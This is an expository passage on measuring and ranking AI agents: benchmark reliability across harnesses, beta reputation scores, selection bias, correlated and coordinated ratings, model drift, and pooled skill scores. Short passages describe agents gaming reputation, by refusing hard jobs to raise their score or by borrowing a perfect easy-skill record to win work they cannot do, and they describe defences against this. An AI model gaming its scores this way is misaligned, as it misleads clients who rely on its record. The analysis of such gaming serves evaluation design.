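Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete agents and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. If scores and abilities follow normal distributions, a reliability of 0.148 means the benchmark ranks two random models correctly about 63% of the time, not much better than chance. This rises to about 87% at 0.841, and to about 92% for two random agents at 0.935.

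The high figures for complete agents apply only to further tasks from the same benchmark. If a client wants a ranking that also holds for other kinds of work, an agent's special strength on one benchmark counts as noise. Based on the estimates for all nine benchmarks together, a ranking of complete agents on 50 tasks from a single benchmark would then have a reliability of only about 0.54.

Hardy and colleagues also define *inter-harness reliability*, which measures how far two harnesses agree about the same models on the same tasks:

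inter-harness reliability = (M + TM/n) / (M + TM/n + MH + R/n)

This value is roughly the correlation we would expect between the models' scores in one harness and in another. The task–model interaction counts as signal here because both harnesses use the same tasks. With the made-up variances from before and 100 tasks, the value is 0.49, even though nothing about the models or tasks has changed.

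The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web is 0.004 to 0.577, so agreement between the two harnesses on that benchmark could be anywhere from almost none to moderate.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the same leaderboard to study this problem more directly in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*. On GAIA, two randomly chosen models ranked in the same order in about 58% of cases when both moved from one harness to the other. On SciCode, the order mostly stayed the same.

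On CORE-Bench Hard, however, they found that models that ranked higher in a specialised harness tended to rank lower in Claude Code, although this benchmark has the highest inter-harness reliability in Hardy and colleagues' analysis. This is probably because Claude Code ran only Claude models there. Small differences can reverse the order of a few similar models, while Hardy and colleagues' estimate covers 34 models of widely varying ability.

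Agents can be ranked reliably even when their scores are unreliable. Unreliable scores matter when an agent has to reach a threshold, such as 80%, before a client will use it. Hardy and colleagues call the reliability of the score *absolute reliability*, and they count shared task and harness effects as noise when they calculate it. Absolute reliability was lower than ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several.

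### What more tasks can achieve

A benchmark's developers can most easily improve its precision by adding tasks, but Hardy and colleagues prove that this has a limit. In the formula for models, adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain n towards zero, leaving

reliability for models with unlimited tasks = M / (M + MH/h)

If some harnesses suit some models better than others, adding tasks without adding harnesses cannot bring reliability to 1. With the made-up variances and two harnesses, going from 100 tasks to an unlimited number raises reliability only from 0.66 to 0.67. Keeping 100 tasks but using four harnesses raises it from 0.66 to 0.79.

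The real benchmarks are already close to the limit of what adding tasks can achieve. Unlimited tasks would add at most 0.097, on the airline tasks, and only 0.005 on Online-Mind2Web. Only CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode could exceed 0.75 by adding tasks alone.

Repeating runs on the same tasks also has limited benefit. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that stable differences between tasks made up 59% to 95% of the variance in a model's results on a coding benchmark, depending on the model. Even unlimited runs would therefore reduce the variance of a model's average score by only 5% to 41%.

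Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks is a better way to rank models on varied work, because a model's particular strength on one benchmark affects every task in it but has less influence on an average over nine. Hardy and colleagues project that, with the total number of tasks fixed, reliability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. Calculations from their standard deviations give similar results for 450 tasks and also show the effect of adding harnesses.

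| How 450 tasks are used | One harness | Four harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| All from one benchmark | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 50 from each of nine benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Running every task in four harnesses quadruples the number of runs, while dividing the tasks among the harnesses adds none. The calculation assumes that all the benchmarks distinguish models equally well, but they do not. Removing CORE-Bench Hard from the data lowered the estimated reliability more than removing any other benchmark did.

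Broad coverage could also make testing cheaper. The leaderboard's full set of runs cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71. In a separate check, they repeatedly drew 15 random tasks from each benchmark. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, and the same model came first in 83% of the draws. The full ranking may be wrong, so these results show only that most of the tasks have little effect on that ranking.

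To test whether their estimates of model ability hold elsewhere, Hardy and colleagues compared them with results on four other agent benchmarks. When one of these overlapped with a leaderboard benchmark, they removed that benchmark from the leaderboard data and re-estimated the abilities. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. The estimated abilities had an average correlation of 0.789 with the outside results (about 89% of pairs in the same order), compared with 0.463 (about 73%) for each model's average score on the leaderboard.

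The improvement is promising but uncertain. Each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was statistically clear on its own. A combined analysis of 52 results gave a smaller advantage, 0.632 against 0.430. Only nine of the 54 models ran on every benchmark, so a simple average can be lower for a model that ran on harder ones. Part of the improvement may come from correcting for this, and a much simpler adjustment could do the same.

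### How the estimates depend on the data

Eleven of the leaderboard's 13 harnesses ran on only one benchmark. If one of them does well, the data can't show whether it is good in general or only suited to that benchmark. The 95% interval for the standard deviation of harness main effects therefore runs from 0.06 to 1.74, so harnesses might hardly differ on average or might differ more than models do. The interval for model main effects is 0.52 to 1.07. Hardy and colleagues found about even odds that models vary more than harnesses.

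Each benchmark also has only two or three harnesses, so the reliability estimates for models on individual benchmarks are less certain than those for all nine combined. SciCode's 0.811 needs particular caution because every model succeeded at fewer than 10% of its tasks, and at such low rates a small difference in percentage points can be a large difference in log-odds.

The size of the interactions depends on the statistical method as well. Hardy and colleagues repeated their analysis in several ways.

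| Method | Model's main effect | Interaction of model and task | All interactions involving the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, in log-odds | 3.2% | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| Conventional analysis, in log-odds | 3.3% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| Conventional analysis, in percentage points | 2.6% | 4.7% | 7.7% |
| Distances between results | 1.5% | 24.0% | 36.1% |

The last method counts much of the chance variation as interaction, so Hardy and colleagues treat its figures as upper bounds. In all four rows, the interactions together are larger than the model's main effect, by a factor of 1.4 to 24. The conclusion that specific strengths matter more than average differences is therefore better supported than the figure of 2.4.

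Most combinations of task, model and harness ran only once, so the analysis can't separate chance from an effect specific to one combination. Neither this study nor *MedicalHarness* varied the wording of requests, which could add more variation within each agent.

Results also depend on which models a study compares. Wang and colleagues calculated the variance between harnesses for each model and the variance between models for each harness. They then divided the average of the first by the average of the second. With all five models, this ratio was between 0.18 and 0.64 in the four groups of tasks. When they left out two models, it rose from 0.64 to 1.45 on the patient histories. One of the two had scored much lower than the rest on those tasks, so removing it reduced the variance between models.

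According to Wang and colleagues, the ratio was far higher, at 7.8, in an experiment from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, where Zhang and colleagues ran three leading models in three versions of one harness. Changing the model moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points, and the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harness versions.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), by contrast, analyzed many agent benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. Part of this difference may arise because the Harbor-Index collection has nine models but only four harnesses, and a larger group usually has a wider range. The analysis also left out interactions between model and harness.

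Ge and colleagues likewise found that a model's ability depended little on the choice of harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, ability estimates based on all harnesses correlated at 0.974 with estimates based on one harness that every model used. However, the average model had run in only three harnesses, including the shared one, so the two sets of estimates shared much of their data.

Gundlach and colleagues used the leaderboard's data and reached the opposite conclusion, that harnesses explain more of the variance than models do. But they compared results at equal cost. Better models often cost more to run, so adjusting for cost removes some of the real difference between models. Their result is useful to a client with a fixed budget, and it is consistent with models explaining more of the variance when cost is ignored.

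The reliability formula predicts these disagreements because M is smaller among closely matched models. If their general abilities are half as spread out as those of models across the whole leaderboard, reliability with one harness and 50 tasks from each of nine benchmarks drops from 0.75 to 0.43.

A study with few models can also leave the reliability of its scores almost unknown. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three harnesses. Over 60,112 scored answers, the benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation and the harness only 0.5%, but the harness had large effects for some combinations of model and benchmark. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a harness that split up each question lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.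 The reliability of a single combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the score could be worthless or quite good for ranking these models.

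## When a one-number reputation misleads

A single number can describe an agent's average success rate exactly, even if that rate varies widely between tasks, wordings and tool setups. Suppose agent X succeeds at 90% of type A jobs and 40% of type B jobs. The types could be debugging and auditing, or clear requests and vague ones. X and the other lettered agents below are invented.

If 80% of X's jobs are type A, and each new job comes at random from that same mix, its chance of success before anyone knows the type is

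0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

With any number of types, where w is a type's share of the jobs and p its success rate, the overall chance is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Every job has this same chance P of success, and the jobs are independent. A particular record of s successes and f failures therefore has probability P^s × (1 − P)^f, as it would for an agent that succeeds at rate P on every kind of job. The beta score depends on the record only through that expression, so it is as accurate for an agent whose success rate varies between kinds of job as for one whose rate is constant.

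The score's stated uncertainty is also correct. A single result for X has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, of which 0.12 comes from chance within each type and 0.04 from the difference between types. Both average out over many jobs, so after 500 jobs with 400 successes, X's score is 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.018.

ElSalamouny and colleagues reach the same conclusion for an agent with four hidden states, in which it succeeds 100%, 70%, 30% or 0% of the time. If every state is equally likely at each interaction, a single success probability describes the agent completely, and the best estimate of it uses the agent's whole record.

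A simulation also supports the score under these conditions. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a service through which agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Cairn computes a version of the beta score that gives old ratings less weight. When simulated agents each answered correctly with a fixed probability, their final scores differed from the true rates by an average of 0.017.

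### A different mix of jobs

Agent Y succeeds at 70% of both types, so its score after 500 jobs is about 0.70. X's success rate on new jobs is 0.4 + 0.5a, where a is the share that are type A. Y is therefore the better choice when a is below 0.6.

| Share of new jobs that are type A | X's success | Y's success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 70% |
| 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 65% | 70% |
| 20% | 50% | 70% |

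For a client with equal numbers of each type, X would succeed on 65% of jobs, more than eight standard deviations below its score. The small standard deviation is correct only for the old mix. After 5,000 jobs it would shrink to 0.006, but the score would still be 0.80. Gans's benchmark scores mislead in the same way when an organization's workload differs from the benchmark's, although the mix behind X's score is determined by earlier clients.

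The way clients check the work can change too. In their marketplace example, Chishti and colleagues imagine that the debugging specialist has also done ten security audits, checked only by automated scanners. A client who will have experts look for every flaw defines success differently, even though the job is still called a security audit.

Before language-model agents existed, researchers recognized that a one-number reputation can mislead. *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things* (2017) defines the context of trust as the type of task and the environment. According to *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015), trust researchers often keep separate records for different tasks, so a seller can have a good reputation for T-shirts and a poor one for gloves.

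Separate records don't help with a kind of job that an agent has never done. In *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic*, Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013) propose adjusting the old rating by how confident the client is that it still applies. Their example is a sensor that usually fails after sandstorms. An analyst who knows that a reading came after a sandstorm should put little trust in it, whatever the sensor's overall record.

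Under their rule, knowing the context can reduce confidence in a good result but never increase it. This is prudent when the context is unfamiliar, but it ignores information about X. A client with a type A job should expect 90% success, above X's overall score.

Evidence from human freelancers shows that the kind of job matters in practice. In *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2016) predicted workers' performance on more than a million completed tasks from the marketplace oDesk. Models that used feedback by category were up to 25% more accurate than baselines that used feedback alone. Some of these models also allowed workers' quality to change over time, so the improvement may not come entirely from the categories.

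Kokkodis, in *Dynamic, Multi-dimensional, and Skillset-specific Reputation Systems*, found that a reputation tied to skills was better at identifying workers who were likely to underperform. That system also tracked changes over time, so tying reputation to skills may not account for the whole improvement. The study doesn't show how large the effect would be for AI agents, whose strengths may carry over between jobs more or less than people's do.

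### When agents attract the jobs they do well

An agent's mix of jobs can also change as clients learn what it is good at. Suppose that after X's first 500 jobs, clients send it only type A jobs. It succeeds at about 450 of the next 500, and its score rises to 0.85 although its abilities haven't changed. Y's score stays at 0.70. X's lead grows from 10 points to 15, but a client with a type B job would still do much better with Y.

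The new score could mislead clients who rely on it instead of knowing which jobs suit X, but it isn't wrong for everyone. If clients keep choosing X only for type A jobs, X will succeed at 90% of them, and its score will approach that figure.

Selection can even put the better agent behind on every kind of job. Agent Z succeeds at 95% of type A jobs and 50% of type B jobs, so it is better than X at both. But clients give Z mostly hard work, and 80% of its jobs are type B. Its overall success rate is

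0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.59

A client who compares this with X's 0.80 will choose the worse agent for any type of job. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A one-number reputation also gives agents a reason to refuse difficult work, since Z could raise its score to 0.95 by accepting only type A jobs.

A dishonest seller can exploit the same weakness. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. As a partial defence, Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to ratings from more valuable transactions, so that many trivial sales can't outweigh a few important ones.

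Selection also determines which agents get rated. Suppose clients refuse any agent whose beta score is below 0.5. A new agent starts at 0.5, and its score falls below that as soon as it has more failures than successes. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%, chance of this ever happening. A quarter of these good agents would lose all their work through early bad luck, and without new jobs they could never correct their scores.

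Chard and colleagues found a related problem in simulation. They used the F1 score to measure how well Cairn identified agents that always gave wrong answers. F1 is 1 when a system flags every bad agent and no good ones. Cairn's F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher scores, but it fell to 0.07 when they used only partners above fixed thresholds for score and confidence.

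The strict rule stopped the jobs that would have exposed the bad agents. It may still have protected clients who followed it, because they avoided low-scoring agents. But a client who consulted the scores for another purpose would have little evidence to rely on. A marketplace can limit the problem by occasionally sending low-stakes jobs to agents with low or uncertain scores.

### Two hundred ratings from one client

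A long record can contain little evidence if most of it comes from one client. That client may use the same tools and instructions for every job, so an outdated program on its server could cause dozens of failures. One failure under those conditions makes another more likely, so the ratings are correlated.

Let v be the variance of a single result and r the correlation between any two results under shared conditions. The variance of the average of n results is

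[n × v + n(n − 1) × r × v] / n² = (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The first term in the brackets comes from the individual results and the second from all the pairs. With m independent ratings, the variance would be v / m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the factor 1 + (n − 1)r, called the design effect, to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. With r = 0.1, 200 ratings from one setup give about as much information as 10 independent ones (200 / 20.9). No number of ratings from that setup could give more information than 1 / r = 10 independent ones. At r = 1, the group counts as a single observation, a limit that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also describes for related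 test questions.

The same number of ratings is much more informative when they come from more clients. The table assumes that r is 0.1 for ratings from the same client and 0 for ratings from different clients.

| Clients | Ratings from each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 |
| 4 | 50 | 34 |
| 20 | 10 | 105 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 |

With 160 successes in 200 jobs for one client, the ordinary beta formula gives a score of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.03, but the real uncertainty about the agent's success across clients is about 0.13. A simple correction is to enter the effective number of ratings in the formula and count 80% of them as successes, which gives a score of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this substitution a rough approximation, because the design effect corrects the variance but not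 the whole distribution.

The value of r depends on how much the agent's success rate differs between clients:

r = variance of success rates between clients / variance of a single result

For an agent with an average success rate of 80%, r is 0.1 if clients' rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Even if the standard deviation is just 3 points, r is 0.006 and 200 ratings from one client are equivalent to only about 94 independent ratings. If each of X's clients brings only one type of job, the variance between clients is 0.04 out of a total of 0.16, so r is 0.25 and the 200 ratings are equivalent to about 4.

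Measured correlations can be this large, though the available example is not about agents completing jobs. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studied when language models name particular individuals, and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With an average of 20 answers per prompt, the study's 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

The same study shows that the correction doesn't apply to every comparison. Its models all answered the same prompts, so differences between prompts cancelled out in comparisons between models. Likewise, if X and Y both work for the same clients on the same jobs, a difficult client lowers both scores. Treating the comparison as if it had only ten ratings would then understate the evidence. The correction is also unnecessary for a client that has 200 results from its own setup and plans to keep using that setup.

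Ratings can also be correlated because of who gives them. Jøsang and Ismail require independent feedback, which they interpret as not counting the same feedback more than once. This rule excludes duplicates, but not 200 separate ratings from one person with several accounts.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined ratings recorded under ERC-8004, a standard for registering and reviewing AI agents on blockchains. By May 2026, three blockchains held more than 150,000 ratings. The researchers flagged many reviewers as coordinated accounts that probably belonged to the same people.

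| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents with no valid ratings left after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Flagging relies on patterns of behaviour, so some of these reviewers may be genuine. But with shares this large, the number of ratings is a poor measure of how much independent experience a score reflects. Using an effective sample size can correct the uncertainty when honest clients share conditions, but it can't remove the bias from coordinated praise.

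### A changed agent under the same name

The beta score is also based on the assumption that the agent itself stays the same, but Claude Code changed in early 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three product changes that made its results worse for some users.

| Dates | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Users found the agent less intelligent |
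| March 26 to April 10 | After an hour's idle time, a bug deleted earlier reasoning at every turn | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| April 16 to April 20 | New instructions limited the length of responses | One evaluation fell by 3% |

Anthropic explained the first change to users in the product. The second was a mistake that passed code review and automated tests. None of the three changes affected the service that gives developers direct access to the models, so a record kept only for the model might not have reflected any of them. A record kept under the name "Claude Code" would also have misled, because it would have combined several different agents.

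User ratings wouldn't have revealed the problem quickly. Anthropic says it had trouble telling the early complaints from normal variation, and its own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. Detecting a drop from 80% to 77% takes about 3,000 ratings before the change and 3,000 after it, by the formula for comparing two success rates, and the instructions on response length were in use for only four days.

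Changes can also happen at the companies that run models for other developers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the online addresses through which software sends requests to a model. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it returned for the first token of the response. They looked for sudden shifts much larger than each endpoint's usual fluctuations.

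Over more than four months, researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose published weights might lead users to expect stability.

These figures measure changes in output, which may not affect success. A company could cause a shift by replacing the model or by updating its hardware or software. Two companies told Chauvin and colleagues that they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply, so the causes remain unknown. The method also works only on endpoints that return their probabilities, which were 23% of those the researchers could reach on the service OpenRouter.

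### What forgetting can and cannot repair

Reputation systems usually handle such changes with a forgetting factor, which gives old ratings less weight as new ones arrive. Jøsang and Ismail recommend basing the factor on how quickly the agent is likely to change.

One of their examples has 25 successes followed by 25 failures. The table gives the resulting scores on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Forgetting factor | After 25 successes | After 5 failures | After 25 failures |
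|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Forgetting clearly helps after a large and lasting change. Without it, the score is still 0.50 after 25 consecutive failures. But it also limits how much the system can learn about an agent that hasn't changed. With a factor of 0.9, the weights of all past ratings add up to at most

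1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

An agent with an 80% success rate then has a score with a standard deviation of about 0.12, however long its record. If X and Y continue with the original mix of jobs, Y will score higher than X about a quarter of the time, even though X is better on that mix. A factor of 0.99 raises the total weight to 100 ratings, but an old rating then loses half its weight only after 69 new ones.

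ElSalamouny and colleagues found that forgetting old ratings makes sense only when an agent changes occasionally. If it never changes, old ratings remain useful. If it changes at almost every interaction, recent ratings are no better a guide than old ones, and the long-run average is the best estimate. Between these extremes, the error depends heavily on the forgetting factor, which is hard to choose without knowing how often the agent changes.

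A reputation system can discount old ratings by count or by age. If each new rating multiplies the weight of earlier ones by 0.9, the score of an agent that does 1,000 jobs a day depends almost entirely on the last hour. Cairn instead halves the weight of old ratings every three days. This suits services that often break, but at the average rate Chauvin and colleagues observed, an endpoint changes only about once in 14 months, so most of the ratings Cairn discounts would still be relevant.

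Cairn's score also moves towards 0.5 when no new ratings arrive. By its formula, an agent with 40 successes in 50 recent jobs scores 0.77, which falls to 0.65 after nine idle days and 0.52 after 18. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for groups of agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, gives an inactive agent's evidence less weight but leaves the agent's expected score unchanged. Cairn's rule is more cautious, but it makes a good agent with no recent work look mediocre.

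Forgetting does little to help when clients bring different types of job. If all clients permanently switch to mostly type B work, X's score will eventually fall to match, but one score can't fit two clients with different needs at the same time. Suppose X does a long run of type A jobs and then ten of type B. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, its score falls on average from 0.83 to 0.56. X still has a 90% chance of success on type A jobs, so forgetting has made the score less accurate for the next client who has one.

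Forgetting old ratings can also make clustering a bigger problem, because an agent's latest ratings often come from the same client. Selection bias remains, since agents attract suitable jobs in recent work as much as they did in the past. But forgetting does give some rejected agents another chance. In the simulation by Chard and colleagues, agents that had turned bad regained some work as their poor ratings counted for less, and the system then identified them as bad again.

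A rating's age is also a poor guide to its relevance when a company reverses a change. After Anthropic fixed Claude Code in April, ratings from February may have described it better than ratings from early April, when two of the problems overlapped. A forgetting factor still gives more weight to the April ratings.

A marketplace could instead test for the change directly and then decide which parts of the record still apply. The hourly test by Chauvin and colleagues would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. *AgentProv* (2026) detects a substituted model from the tools it chooses in a set of test situations, and it succeeded for all 630 pairs of models in its experiments. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a subtler case, in which a provider sends only some requests to another model. It adjusts for ordinary differences in settings and then counts the responses that remain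 unlikely for the advertised model.

These tests can detect that the model or its output has changed, but not that its success rate has fallen. They could also miss a harness bug like the one in Claude Code, which appeared only after an hour of idle time. After an alarm or an announced update, a marketplace could rerun a fixed set of jobs and compare the results with earlier runs. If the success rate has changed, it can start a new record. Otherwise, it can keep the old ratings at full weight, whereas a forgetting factor would discount them.

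## Scores that depend on the task and the setup

A marketplace can compute a separate beta score for each type of job in an agent's record. After its first 500 jobs, agent X would have scores of about 0.90 for type A and 0.40 for type B instead of a single 0.80, and each client could use the score for their type of job.

Real work includes more than two types of task. With 10 task types and 5 tool setups, each agent needs 50 scores, one for each combination, or cell. If an agent's 500 jobs are spread evenly across the cells, each cell gets 10. A cell with 8 successes and 2 failures has a score of 0.75, but the 95% interval for the agent's true success rate there runs from about 0.48 to 0.94.

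Jobs are rarely spread evenly across cells. If half of the 500 jobs fall into five popular cells, the other 45 cells average fewer than six each. The ordinary beta score is also biased toward 0.5 in such cells because it starts there. An agent that succeeds at 80% of every kind of job would average 0.70 in cells with four jobs and score 0.50 in cells it had never tried.

### Partial pooling

A better starting point for a thin cell is the agent's own overall success rate. *Partial pooling* combines the two:

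cell score = (w × overall rate + successes in cell) / (w + jobs in cell)

The *prior weight*, w, is the number of jobs the overall rate counts as. With an overall rate of 0.80 and a weight of 10, every cell starts as if it already had 8 successes in 10 jobs.

| Record in the cell | Raw success rate | Ordinary beta score | Partially pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jobs | – | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 success in 4 jobs | 0.25 | 0.33 | 9/14 = 0.64 |
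| 16 successes in 40 jobs | 0.40 | 0.40 | 24/50 = 0.48 |

Three failures in four jobs could be bad luck for an agent that usually succeeds, so the score stays fairly close to 0.80. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation for 24 failures in 40 jobs, so the score then depends mostly on the cell's own record. A weight of zero would give the raw rates, and a very large weight would give every cell the same score.

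The right weight depends on how much the agent's true success rate varies between cells. If m is the average rate and V is the variance of the true rates,

w = m(1 − m) / V − 1

If the average success rate is 0.80, a weight of 10 is right when the cells' success rates have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the weight should be 63, because the cells are so similar that the overall rate is a good estimate for each one. If it is 20 points, the weight should be 3.

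The variance of the observed rates overstates V because it includes chance variation. Suppose an agent averages 0.80 over cells of 10 jobs each, and its observed rates have a variance of 0.029. Chance accounts for about half of that, which leaves 0.0145 for V and gives a weight of 10. Without this correction, the weight would be 4.5, and the scores would react too strongly to a few lucky or unlucky jobs.

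The overall rate can also be the wrong starting point. If other agents' results show that a type of task is one unit of log-odds harder than this agent's usual work, the agent's expected success rate falls from 80% to about 60%. With 0.60 as the starting point, a record of 1 success in 4 gives a score of 0.50 instead of 0.64. A marketplace can make this adjustment only if it compares agents with one another.

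### Learning from other agents' records

A new agent has completed too few jobs to show how much its success rate varies between cells. A *hierarchical Bayesian model* estimates this variation from many agents at once. Its lower level describes each agent's success rates, and its upper level describes how those rates are distributed across agents, including their average and spread. The upper level then provides a starting point for estimating the success rates of an agent with a short record.

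Researchers built such models for software agents long before language-model agents existed. In *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation*, Teacy, Luck and colleagues give the example of a client that has dealt with 20 providers, all of them bad. The client should expect a new provider to be bad too until it proves otherwise. If 10 had been good and 10 bad, the client should have no strong expectation either way.

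The same model, called HABIT, can use evidence about one kind of task to predict performance on another. For example, a search engine that finds text well may also find images well. HABIT learns how strongly the two abilities are correlated from engines that clients have rated on both, so it needs enough engines with both ratings. In experiments, its predictions of how much a client would gain from a provider were up to twice as accurate as those of an earlier model. Hendrix, Gal and Pfeffer (2009), in *Using hierarchical bayesian models to learn about reputation*, also estimated the competence of individuals jointly with that of the whole population. Simulated agents that chose partners this way did better than agents using other probabilistic models, even when many of the reports they bought were unreliable.

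Some models learn the groups from data. *Statistical relational learning of trust* (Rettinger, Nickles and Tresp, 2010) sorts eBay sellers and the items they sold into clusters and infers the number of clusters from the data. This could help a marketplace that doesn't know which task types to use. *Bayesian Modelling of Community-Based Multidimensional Trust in Participatory Sensing under Data Sparsity* (Venanzi, Teacy and colleagues, 2015) treats people who report measurements as members of communities, so that the system needs fewer reports from each person.

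### Choosing language-model agents by skill

*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) compares a single score, separate scores for each skill and partially pooled scores for language-model agents. To pool scores, Xia and Wang count a job in a related skill as a fraction, such as a tenth, of a job in the skill being scored.

A simulation with 12 agents and four skills measured how far the chosen agent fell short of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. When agents differed greatly and had only one result per skill, the average shortfall was 0.176 with a separate score for each skill and 0.107 with scores pooled across skills. The two methods converged as the number of results per skill grew. When agents were much alike, a single score was good enough. Pooling across unrelated skills made the choices slightly worse, unless the system first estimated from the data which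 skills were related.

Xia and Wang then used published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, such as those for payments, music and notes. The agents combined older models, such as GPT-4o, with different harnesses. The best single agent succeeded at 48.8% of 168 tasks. Choosing the best agent for each app raised this to 54.2%, and choosing the best for each task would have raised it to 79.8%.

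The gain of 5.4 percentage points is probably too high, because the same runs were used to choose the agents and to evaluate the choice. Choosing by app can then never do worse than using one agent throughout, even if every difference between apps is luck. The gains in average score, which gives partial credit, were also largest where there were the fewest runs per agent and app, and so where luck could affect the results most. They were between 0.059 and 0.089 in three subsets with about 9 to 12 runs, 0.041 in the full set with 24, and only 0.010 in a harder set with about 48. Xia and Wang attribute the pattern to how closely the skills are related, but the number of runs could also explain it. A fair test would be to choose agents on half of the tasks and evaluate the choice on the other half.

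Pooling also lets an agent use a good record in an easy skill to win work in another. Xia and Wang added an invented agent with a perfect record in note-taking and no phone tasks. Its estimated score for phone tasks, counting each note-taking job as a tenth, was

(0.1 × 24 × 1) / (0.1 × 24) = 1

The tenth and the number of jobs both cancel out, so a single note-taking job has the same effect as 24. The system then sent phone tasks to an agent that couldn't do them, and the shortfall from the best agent rose from 0 to 0.94. Limiting how many jobs an agent can borrow from would not help. Using the beta score as the overall rate would make the trick a little harder, since one success gives only 0.67, but 24 still give 0.96.

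The defence that worked was to borrow evidence from related skills only for agents with at least one direct result in the skill. An attacker could get around it by failing one phone task, but then needed 64 perfect note-taking jobs to win phone work again. After two failed phone tasks, even 64 were not enough. The rule disadvantages honest agents with no direct results, because it ignores their related experience when they have no other evidence.

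### Predicting success on a single task

Task types are crude, since two debugging jobs can differ greatly in difficulty. Ge and colleagues instead predict success on each coding task from a description of that task. They start with published results for many agents and use the Rasch model to estimate an ability for each agent and a difficulty for each task. They then describe every task in numbers and look for a weighted sum that reproduces the difficulties:

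predicted difficulty = constant + weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

Some features are ratings by language models. Claude Opus 4.6 grades properties such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs and how hard the cause of the bug would be to find, while an agent built on GPT-5.4 explores the code and rates its size and complexity. Other features come from an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the task's text and reference solution.

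For a new task, the predicted difficulty takes the place of the unknown one in the Rasch formula.

Ge and colleagues tested the predictions on tasks they had withheld. The table shows how often each method predicted a higher chance of success for a run that succeeded than for one that failed. Guessing would score 50%. The GSO benchmark tests agents on making programs run faster. The task features here are the language models' ratings, and the last column comes from a Rasch model fitted to data that included the results on the withheld tasks.

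| Benchmark | Agent's average success rate | Features of request and code | Features of request, code, tests and solution | Results on the tasks themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.8% | 79.7% | 84.5% | 94.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 65.6% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 91.8% |
| GSO | 71.8% | 71.3% | 77.4% | 91.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 73.2% | 79.6% | 79.9% | 93.2% |

The agent's average success rate is in effect a one-number reputation. A predictive model clearly does better than this single score when it has all the information, including the reference solution and tests. But a client who needs a bug fixed has no reference solution and often no tests. With only the request and the code, the model keeps most of its advantage on three benchmarks and loses all of it on GSO.

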